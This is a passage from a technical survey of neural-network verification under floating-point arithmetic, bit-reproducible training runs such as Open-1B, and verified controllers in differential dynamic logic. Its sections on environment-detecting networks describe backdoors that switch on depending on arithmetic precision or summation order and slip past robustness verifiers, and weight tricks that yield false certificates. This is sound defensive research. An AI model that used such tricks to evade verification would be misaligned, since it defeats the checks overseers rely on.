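The most common property is robustness. Suppose a network classifies an image as a 3. The region might contain every image that differs from this one by at most 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier tries to prove that 3 has the highest score for every image in the region. A proof does not show that the label is right, since the network could give every image in the region the same wrong label. It also covers only images near the ones someone chose to check.

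Some verifiers turn the network and the property into constraints for a solver, which either finds a violation or proves that none exists. For networks that use ReLU, the function max(0, z), this problem is NP-complete. Other verifiers pass bounds through the layers. Take a network with one neuron,

y = max(0, 2a − b − 0.5),

where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest value of 2a − b − 0.5 comes from the smallest a and the largest b, and is 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. The largest is 2.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.3. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and y lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Two short calculations therefore prove that y exceeds 0.5 for every input in the region. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this interval.

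Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are much too wide. Suppose a lies in an interval of width 0.2, two neurons copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't track that the copies are equal. The CROWN family of verifiers instead bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the inputs, so a − a cancels. If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the input region and treat each part separately. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best real-valued verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons.

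### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier's proofs hold for the network over the real numbers. A practically sound verifier's proofs hold for every output the deployed program could return at its precision, whichever order it might add numbers in, so they treat that order as a demonic choice.

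Careful verifiers round their intervals outwards, as the verified interval-iteration planner does, so each interval contains the real result. It also contains the result of any program that does the same operations in the same order at the same precision. Szász and colleagues prove that it may miss the result of a program that uses another order. One of their examples, in 64-bit arithmetic, is

1 + 1 + ... + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53, with 512 ones.

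Evaluating this from left to right gives 512 without any rounding, so the interval contains only 512. But if a program starts with 2^53 and adds the ones separately, every addition rounds back to 2^53, just as 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the final result is 0.

### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues built such sums into a classifier of handwritten digits. A neuron computes the sum from its weights, and the result switches a backdoor on or off. The network classifies 98.11% of the test digits correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

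The sum (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, so its result reveals the precision. Three other sums reveal the order of additions. In PyTorch on a GPU, one of these three switched the backdoor on when images were processed one at a time and left it off for batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration counted as detecting a backdoor if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

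| Backdoor reacts to | Where it switched on | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | In all runs at the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy to catch | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

The last row is the weakest evidence against the verifiers, because none of the tested environments used an order that triggered this backdoor. Szász and colleagues reply that it is hard to list all the orders a complex environment might use. The precision result is harder to excuse, because every configuration certified some images for a network that misreads almost every digit at the other common precision.

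Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can make verified robustness claims false. Their attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions, but the order-based backdoors work even when both use the same precision.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

These attacks require someone to choose the weights maliciously. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary networks, using a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's margin can change. The margin is the winning class's lead over another class. Moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L · d, so the certifier accepts an image if

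margin > L · ε,

where ε is the largest distance allowed. With a margin of 0.5, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.36 and the image passes.

Tobler and colleagues' certifier uses exact fractions, so it never rounds, but its theorem assumes that the network's arithmetic does not round either. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at tiny distances, from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. At the usual distances, a search among the certified test images found none.

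Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Over the reals, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the differences between scores. The altered digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

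The certifier's correctness theorem still holds, because it is about the real-valued network. Proving more about the certifier's code would not remove these false certificates.

### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray's repair bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs, for every input within ε. Suppose rounding can change any margin by at most 0.05. A computed margin of 0.5 could then have a true value as low as 0.45. Moving the input can reduce that by 0.36, to 0.09, and rounding at the new input can reduce it to 0.04. The margin is still positive, so the certificate is safe. If rounding could change a margin by 0.08, the same calculation would give -0.02, and the certifier would have to withhold the certificate.

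A worst-case bound of this kind need not depend on the order of additions. For the sum with 512 ones, the standard bound multiplies the number of additions by 2^−53 and by the sum of the absolute values, which gives about 1,026. This bound allows both 512 and 0, so a certifier using it could not claim that the result is 512. The drawback is that it could not claim this even if the program always added from left to right.

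Murray's certifier rejects every certificate that the searches refuted. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and handled a test set of 500,000 examples. Accounting for rounding eliminates few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a 64-bit run before deployment recover most of those lost. The GPU version of ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, loses most of its certificates on most of the same networks when it calculates in 32-bit arithmetic.

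The method covers networks with fully connected layers and functions such as ReLU that need no rounding, but not tanh or the sigmoid. Murray reports that real-valued Lipschitz certification has reached networks with billions of parameters, far larger than the image and tabular classifiers in these tests. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, taking some facts about matrix norms as axioms, but the results came from a Python certifier, and nobody has proved that it refines the method in the theorem.

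### Verifying the code bit by bit

A verifier could avoid error bounds by reasoning about the exact bits that a program computes. The SoftSign function shows how different the bits can be from the mathematics. It is

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|),

and some networks use it because it is cheaper to compute than similar functions. Over the reals, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a sum halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the rule for ties rounds it up. The denominator then grows by too much, so the quotient falls.

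Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on C code for neural networks. C code specifies details, including the order of operations, that ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks, leaves open. Their benchmark has 912 tasks with known answers, from single functions such as SoftSign to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per task.

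| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% wrongly. Most wrong answers were false alarms, but in all ten of its wrong answers, PeSCo declared faulty code safe. Many of the errors involved functions such as the exponential, for which the C language does not specify an exact result. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes.

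Scale was a greater problem. On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the tasks about single layers, which had 2 to 10 inputs, but under 10% in every category of whole networks. Among the realistic tasks, the largest networks on which any verifier succeeded had two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks on these networks, and the other seven verifiers solved none. On one set of artificial networks, ESBMC produced no safety proofs once the layers had more than four neurons, although it still found some violations.

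Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 231 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

The same study suggests that rounding rarely matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic had found violations of 208 properties, and the C code reproduced the violation for all but two.

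### TorchLean's single graph

People usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and verify what the file describes. Each conversion can change what the network computes, for example if two programs pad images differently. TorchLean, first released in February 2026 and later revised, uses a single definition of the network in Lean for training, running and proof. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns this definition into a computation graph, a list of operations in which each uses only earlier results.

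The neuron above becomes a short graph that multiplies the inputs by 2 and −1, adds −0.5 and applies ReLU. The graph gives 1 over the reals for a = 1 and b = 0.5, and 0.7 to 1.3 over intervals for the earlier region. It rounds after each operation when run over 32-bit numbers. Because all three calculations use the same graph, there is no exported copy that could differ from the original. Lean's type checker also rejects operations on arrays of incompatible shapes, a common source of bugs.

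TorchLean defines 32-bit arithmetic in two ways. One models it bit by bit, including infinities and "not a number", and can run inside Lean. The other calculates each result exactly and then rounds it, which makes error bounds easier to prove. George and colleagues prove that the two versions agree on basic arithmetic as long as no operation overflows or produces a special value. Error bounds proved for the rounded version therefore also hold for bit-level runs that meet these conditions.

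The bit-level model runs very slowly. In one test, part of the training of a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. Lean also has fast built-in floating-point numbers, but their operations run outside its logic, so the kernel cannot reason about them. A theorem about a program on real hardware needs an explicit assumption that the hardware agrees with the bit-level model.

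The step from source program to graph is also only partly proven. George and colleagues prove that compilation preserves meaning for a restricted class of programs that compute outputs but do no training. They leave a proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

### The backpropagation theorem

Backpropagation computes a gradient by working backwards from the output. For the neuron at a = 1 and b = 0.5, ReLU's input is positive, so its derivative is 1. Multiplying by the weights gives a gradient of 2 for a and −1 for b. If a value feeds several later operations, the program adds the gradients that come back from each.

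TorchLean's theorem says that for a graph G, an input x and any list s of weights for the outputs,

backprop(G, x, s) = J(x)ᵀ s,

where J(x) is the matrix of the graph's exact partial derivatives. The theorem holds for every well-formed graph whose operations all have correct derivative rules. Anyone who adds an operation has to prove one new rule, and the theorem then applies to every network that uses it.

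Matrix multiplication, convolution, tanh and softmax have rules that hold everywhere. The rules for ReLU, logarithms and square roots hold only where the derivative exists, so if a ReLU receives exactly 0, the theorem does not apply and the program follows a fixed convention. George and colleagues do not claim the theorem for pooling layers, complete GPT-style networks or GPU code.

Certigrad assumed its calculus as axioms, while TorchLean uses derivatives that Mathlib defines and proves facts about. But Certigrad's theorem covers graphs with random draws inside them, while TorchLean's covers only deterministic graphs. Both theorems are about real numbers, so neither covers floating-point rounding.

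### Checking certificates from other solvers

Unverified specialised solvers produce the best bounds, and TorchLean can check their results much as the verified planner checks SoPlex's. The solver supplies an interval for every operation in the graph. The checker recomputes each interval from the ones before it and accepts the solver's interval if it contains the recomputed one. For the neuron's output, it would accept 0.6 to 1.4 but reject 0.8 to 1.3, because the recomputed lower end is 0.7.

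George and colleagues prove that if every interval passes, every value in the graph lies within its interval. The proof covers a limited set of operations. Only some of the rules for the tighter linear bounds have proofs.

TorchLean's interval method proved none of 30 robustness problems for digit networks, while its linear bounds proved 6, in 14 to 23 seconds depending on the version. An outside solver reported 13 in about 8 seconds, but those count as TorchLean results only after the checker accepts their certificates. The checks in this test used Lean's fast built-in numbers, so they depend on arithmetic that Lean's kernel cannot check. For a much smaller classifier, with 64 inputs and no hidden layer, checking a certificate took about 0.03 milliseconds.

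### Contracts for GPU code

Large networks need GPU kernels, small programs that do operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. TorchLean can call such kernels, but to Lean they are only declared functions with no definition to reason about. Each comes with a contract of the form

kernel(x) ≈ specified 32-bit result for x.

The contract lists conditions such as the shape and layout of the data, the rounding rule and the order of additions. Depending on the kernel, the two sides must agree exactly or within a tolerance. George and colleagues test these contracts but do not claim to have proved them. This let them run small language models and image generators on a GPU with almost no proof work, but any theorem about those runs depends on the contracts.

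TorchLean's proofs about FlashAttention, a fast way to calculate the attention step in language models, do not cover the GPU kernel, which is only tested. FlashAttention processes the data in blocks, which changes the order of the arithmetic. TorchLean has a theorem that a mathematical description of FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. In the simplified version that George and colleagues print, the description is defined as ordinary attention, so the equality holds by definition.

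Tests could easily miss the backdoors described above. A kernel that adds in an unexpected order may match its specification on all ordinary weights and still return 0 instead of 512 for weights an attacker chose. Ruling this out would require either proving an error bound for the particular network, as Murray's method does, or fixing the order of additions.

Fixing the order of operations makes verification much easier. Szász and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed program is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact order, precision and rounding rules. The next section describes a training run that controls its arithmetic this tightly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as multiples of a fixed small unit and has a known limit on its rounding error. Adding these numbers is whole-number addition, so the order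 makes no difference unless there is overflow.

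## Open-1B: repeating a training run bit for bit to fix which model a proof covers

A theorem about a trained network can cover every set of weights that training might produce, as MLCert's bound does, or only one set, as Murray's robustness certificates do. Theorems about one set are usually stronger, but they don't cover the different weights that retraining can produce. The weights can differ even with the same code, data and random seed, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order on each run.

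Suppose a verifier proves that a network labels a certain photograph, and every image close to it, as a cat. A second training run with the same recipe might produce a network that labels the photograph as a dog. The proof still holds for the first network, but it doesn't cover the second.

### How much one bit can change

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how small a difference can make two training runs diverge. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one starting weight in the second run, by the smallest amount that 32-bit floating point allows. For example, −0.0066514308 might become −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

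Networks with similar accuracy can give different answers. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change, and found that pairs of them disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. Networks that started from entirely different random weights disagreed on 10.7%. Summers and Dinneen saw the same pattern in a small language model and a larger image classifier, though all of these networks were small by today's standards. But in networks without a hidden layer, a one-bit change altered no predictions.

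The timing of a change also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) kept all the randomness in two runs identical and changed the weights of one run once. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led to a different network, but later the same change did not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar early effect from a perturbation of size 10^−7. In an ordinary run, rounding differences can occur at every step, including during this sensitive early period.

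A theorem about every possible result of training therefore has to hold for networks that disagree on a tenth of their inputs. MLCert's bound holds for all of them, but a proof about a network's output on one photograph usually could not. The alternative is to control the arithmetic tightly enough that the training recipe can produce only one network.

### What a reproducible run has to fix

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger and requires the same result to the last bit on different hardware. Many machine-learning libraries have a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that PyTorch guarantees its results only for one release on one platform.

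In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training run other people can repeat on different hardware. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the sources of variation they had to remove. All the results below are Gensyn's own.

| Source of variation | What can differ | Open-1B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sums | Each chip splits a long sum among its units in its own way | One fixed order on every chip |
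| Fused operations | a × b + c may round once or twice | Always round twice |
| Tiny numbers | Some chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero | Always replace them |
| Random generators | The same seed gives different numbers on different chips | Compute the i-th number from the seed and i alone |
| Data order | The order of the examples may depend on the number of GPUs | One numbered stream of text |
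| Communication | The network library chooses how to combine results from several machines | One fixed pairing of machines |

A fused operation combines a multiplication with an addition or subtraction and rounds only once, at the end, which can change the result. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, a chip that computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 as a fused operation gets 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001. A chip that also rounds after the multiplication turns 1.0201 into 1.02 and gets 0. Compilers for different chips differ in whether they fuse these steps, so Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the choice instead of leaving it to the compiler.

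The rule for tiny numbers comes from Apple's GPUs, which replace them with zero. RepOps makes NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors do the same, although both can handle such numbers. Division also needs a rule, because an ordinary processor rounds the exact quotient, while an NVIDIA GPU may multiply by a rounded reciprocal. RepOps always multiplies by the same precomputed reciprocal.

Open-1B also does most of its matrix multiplication on 8-bit whole numbers, so the order of those sums makes no difference.

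### One step on 48 GPUs and on one

Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 80,957 steps, using six machines with eight GPUs each. In a typical step, each GPU processes six small batches and adds up their gradients. Each machine then adds the results of its eight GPUs in numerical order. Finally, the six machines combine their totals g0 to g5 as

((g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3)) + (g4 + g5).

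The data come from a single stream that depends only on the seed and the published dataset. The training program cuts this stream into numbered windows and deals them out to the GPUs in turn. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU gets each window, but not the windows or their order. For example, window 50 goes to GPU 2 with 48 GPUs, and would go to GPU 18 with 32.

To replay a step on one computer, the audit program does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another and adds the gradients in exactly the grouping above. It can run on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. It then updates the weights and checks the result against the hash Gensyn published for that step. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. Open-1B's hashes cover the data, the weights, the gradients and the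 internal state of the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into updates.

Gensyn tested this method on its own training run. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times, and each time the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The team then compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes.

Gensyn published a full checkpoint every 100 steps, so someone checking step 12,345 would load checkpoint 12,300 and replay the steps from there. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. A home computer would take much longer.

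For this reason, Gensyn wants many people to share the audit. The checkpoints divide the run into 810 segments, and an H100 could replay a typical one in about a day. If replaying each segment from its published starting checkpoint reproduces the next published checkpoint, the whole run leads from the first weights to the last. A proof by forward simulation combines single steps in the same way.

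The argument holds only if auditors replay every segment. If the trainer tampered with one segment and auditors replay a random 90%, they have a 10% chance of missing it. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a trainer would not need to tamper with many steps.

### The cost

The table shows training speed in thousands of tokens per second, without the time for hashing.

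| GPUs | Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | PyTorch's lead over 8-bit RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 6.8 times |
| 48 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 times |

The last column compares different precisions. With 16-bit numbers on both sides, PyTorch is 12.2 times as fast on 8 GPUs and 8.8 times as fast on 48. The lead shrinks with more GPUs partly because the slow network between the machines slows PyTorch more. Hashing every step lowers Open-1B's speed on 48 GPUs to 169,000 tokens per second, so PyTorch would have been about 6.7 times as fast as the released run. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

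Open-1B also scores lower than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, with 50.1 against 61.5 on one set of ten standard tests. This is mostly because OLMo's developers used ten times as many training tokens. Open-1B's 8-bit arithmetic may also have lowered its score. When Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design on the same data in 16-bit PyTorch, the two training losses ended about 0.2 apart, which means that one model typically gives the correct next token about 20% more probability than the other.

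### Other ways to check a training run

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, avoids the overhead of fixed arithmetic by accepting approximate matches. The trainer saves checkpoints, and an auditor retrains from each one to the next and accepts the result if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite several papers that show how a dishonest trainer can forge such a record. The tolerance that allows for rounding differences also leaves room for deliberate changes. Frequent checkpoints help, but Srivastava and colleagues estimate that comparing the weights at every step would take over 140 times as much storage as their own method.

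Their method lets an auditor reproduce the trainer's weights exactly on a different GPU by recording how the trainer rounded. Both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation, such as a convolution. This removes most differences, except when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both round to two decimals. The trainer gets 1.23501 and rounds up to 1.24, while the auditor gets 1.23499 and would round down to 1.23. If the trainer has recorded "up", the auditor also rounds to 1.24.

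The auditor can't copy every rounding direction, though. If the trainer gets 1.24001 and the auditor gets 1.23999, both should round to 1.24. The trainer rounds down to get there, but if the auditor also rounded down, it would get 1.23. The trainer therefore records the direction only for values close to a rounding boundary.

Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training runs exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. Their method depends on a bound on how much two GPUs' results can differ in one operation. They chose this bound from experience with standard operations.

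If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, the two sides can find the first disagreement by binary search. They compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge then needs to rerun only the training between two adjacent checkpoints. Cryptographic proofs would make the auditor's rerun unnecessary, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images.

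With *Hawkeye*, the trainer doesn't have to change anything. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix units to work out how they add and round, which NVIDIA only partly documents. For 16-bit numbers, Ampere units add eight products at a time to the running total, and the newer Hopper units add sixteen. An auditor can reproduce either method on an ordinary processor, and all 100,000 random test multiplications matched the GPU exactly.

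Badash and colleagues have not yet built this into a whole model, and it is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 50 seconds. At that speed, one processor would need roughly half a year to do the matrix multiplications in a single training step for a model of Open-1B's size. Badash and colleagues suggest that a GPU version could be faster.

Determinism alone need not slow training much, judging by DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own and made the GPU add partial gradients in a fixed order instead of in order of arrival. Its matrix multiplication reportedly matched or exceeded the speed of a standard method in most major cases. But determinism alone lets auditors repeat a run exactly only on suitable hardware, whereas Open-1B's auditors can use whatever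 hardware they own.

### What a hash settles

A theorem about one particular set of weights doesn't require anyone to repeat the training. If a verifier has proved something about the weights in a file, anyone using that file only needs to check that its hash matches the one in the theorem, without knowing where the weights came from.

Certigrad's theorem concerns a training program, and by itself it doesn't show that a particular model file came from that program. Replaying the run in a complete audit could show that. It could also show that the trainer used only the published data, which nobody can determine by looking at the weights.

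Neither the hash nor the audit establishes how the model behaves. A network that labels every image 7 also has a hash, and an auditor could replay its training without finding anything wrong. The audit only shows which data the trainer used, so Donaghy and colleagues overstate the case when they write that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present. Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, and if someone had planted a backdoor in a few of them before publication, every replay would reproduce the backdoor.

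Replays also reproduce bugs in the training code, because the auditor uses the same library as the trainer. In an earlier run of Open-1B, the attention code returned gradients of exactly zero for part of the network. The team noticed because other gradients slowly grew, and fixed the code before the final run. An audit of the faulty run would have confirmed those zeros. To find such a bug, somebody would have to compare the code with a specification of the correct gradient, as the proofs in Certigrad and TorchLean do.

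Some properties of training conflict with a public audit. Differential privacy, for example, depends on secret noise, but an auditor needs the seed to replay the run, and anyone with the seed can calculate the noise. The auditor also needs the data that the noise was meant to protect.

### Fine-tuning and quantization

Fine-tuning trains an existing network further for a new purpose, which changes its weights. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Either one produces a new file with a new hash, and a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones.

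Take the neuron from the previous section,

y = max(0, 2a − b − 0.5),

with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output is at least 0.7, so it always exceeds 0.5. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weight 2 to 1.8. The smallest output is then 1.62 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.52, so the property still holds, but only the new calculation shows this. If someone then rounds the weights to multiples of 0.25, 1.8 becomes 1.75 and the smallest output falls to 0.475. The property is now false.

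If a program found the proof automatically, one can run the program again on the new weights. A proof that people wrote for particular weights may take much more work to redo. A theorem can also cover many weight files at once, for example every neuron of this form whose first weight is at least 1.8, so fine-tuning that stays within this range needs no new proof.

Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks are far less sensitive to small changes than randomly initialised ones, so two fine-tuning runs from the same weights may end up close together. But sensitivity varies greatly between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes makes language models more sensitive.

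### The same weights on other hardware

Serving the same model file on different hardware can change the outputs, even though the file's hash stays the same. Changing the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together, can also change them, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order for a larger batch.

In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether six image generators could reproduce their images exactly. Repeating a run under identical conditions always gave the same image to the last bit. But with Emu3.5, all 100 images changed when the GPU generated them in a batch instead of alone, even with the same prompt and settings. Another model gave different images on two types of GPU every time. The changed images were usually just as good, although some with digits or counters were visibly worse. HiDream-O1 gave identical images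 alone and in batches at two of the three precisions tested.

Whether a proof still holds after such a change depends on how it treats rounding. For the neuron with weight 1.8, the smallest output is 0.02 above the limit, and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes it by less than a millionth. A proof that allows for rounding error would cover any order of addition at that precision. A proof about the exact bits covers new hardware only if that hardware produces the same bits.

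Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, get identical bits on different GPUs for the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model. Their program chooses the order of addition based only on the matrix sizes. In seven test cases, it gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, while an earlier method that used NVIDIA's own library never did. Their guarantee does not cover the attention step.

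They also found a difference unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different inputs. In one comparison, up to 37.6% of the prompts appeared to give different answers on different GPUs because of this. A theorem about a model's answers therefore has to fix both the weights and the text that the surrounding software adds.

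Like new hardware, a software update can change the results of an unchanged program. Yang and colleagues point out that a new graphics driver can do this because the driver sometimes performs the last stage of compilation. They built a checker that compares two compiled GPU programs and accepts them as equivalent only if it establishes that they always return the same bits. If it accepts a new version of a GPU program, a proof about the old version's exact results carries over. The checker doesn't cover what the driver does afterwards, so that stage remains in the trusted base.

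## VeriPhy and VerSAILLE: controllers proved safe down to code, and with a neural network inside

A proof about a fixed set of weights can establish what a network outputs. If the network drives a car, proving that the car won't hit anything requires a model of the physics as well as the program, because collisions also depend on how the car moves between outputs.

### Programs that contain motion

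Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for programs that contain differential equations. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls them hybrid programs, because they combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion. Here is a small one for a car that approaches an obstacle:

```
repeat any number of times:
    either  a := −B
    or      check d ≥ safe(v);  a := A
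    if v = 0 and a < 0:  a := 0
    t := 0
    move:   d' = −v,  v' = a,  t' = 1   while t ≤ T and v ≥ 0
```

The car is d metres from the obstacle and drives at speed v. In each cycle the controller either brakes at rate B or, if the check succeeds, accelerates at rate A. In the last line, the distance shrinks at rate v, the speed changes at rate a, and t is a clock. Each period of motion can last any time up to T seconds, so the controller runs at least once every T seconds.

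The dL formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of program α. If α leaves a choice open, P must hold for every option (demonic choice). dL discards any run in which a check fails, so a controller whose checks always failed would count as safe because it had no runs. In this program braking has no check, so the controller can always brake.

### The braking distance

Suppose the speed is 10 m/s, A is 2 m/s², B is 5 m/s² and T is 0.1 s. A car that brakes from speed v travels v²/(2B) before it stops, which is 10 m here. If it first accelerates for one cycle, it travels

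vT + ½AT² = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 m

and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs another 10.2²/10 = 10.404 m to stop, or 11.414 m in total. So the check in the program should use

safe(v) = vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 11.2 m from the obstacle, the car can still stop with 1.2 m to spare. If it accelerates for one more cycle, it will hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s even if it then brakes fully.

To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, we need a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here it is d ≥ v²/(2B), which says that the car can still stop in time. Let m = d − v²/(2B) be the distance to spare. As the car moves, m changes at the rate

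−v − v·a/B.

During braking a = −B, so the rate is −v + v = 0 and the car's spare distance stays constant. During acceleration the rate is −1.4v, so the car loses 1.4 m of spare distance for every metre it drives. Over 1.01 m it loses 1.414 m, which again gives a required distance of 11.414 m.

The second calculation didn't require solving the equations of motion. dL allows proofs of this kind in general, so it can handle differential equations whose solutions nobody can write as a formula. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks dL proofs with a core of under 2,000 lines, but it relies on outside solvers, Mathematica or Z3, for real arithmetic.

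The resulting theorem is about the model, and it holds for any number of cycles and any positive values of A, B and T. Platzer points out that renaming a proved model of a bouncing ball to `car.kyx` would not make any actual car safer.

### VeriPhy: from the model to a sandbox

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes an automatic pipeline from a proved dL model to machine code. The code is a sandbox, a program that passes on an unverified controller's commands only after checking them. The main example is a robot that sets its speed directly and can stop almost at once. It may drive at any speed up to V if its distance d to the obstacle is at least εV, where ε is the longest possible control cycle. Otherwise it must stop. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the robot must stop when d is below 5.5 cm.

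The first link is the safety proof for this model in KeYmaera X. A method called ModelPlex then derives two formulas from the model and its proof, to be checked while the robot runs. The controller monitor compares the proposed speed v⁺ with what the model allows:

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

If the check fails, the sandbox stops the robot instead. The plant monitor checks whether the world behaves as the model assumes. For the robot it requires that the time t⁺ since the last decision is at most ε, and that the new distance reading satisfies

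d⁺ ≥ v · (ε − t⁺).

The robot must have enough room to continue at its present speed until the longest allowed cycle ends. Suppose it was 6 cm from an obstacle and has driven toward it at 25 cm/s for 0.2 s. According to the model, it should now be 1 cm away, and the monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.5 cm. Requiring exactly 1 cm would cause constant alarms, because sensors are never that precise.

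Bohrer and colleagues prove that the sandbox keeps the robot safe as long as the plant monitor's condition holds. If an obstacle rushes towards the robot and the condition fails, the sandbox raises an alarm and hands control to unverified recovery code, and the proof no longer guarantees safety.

### VeriPhy: from real numbers to machine code

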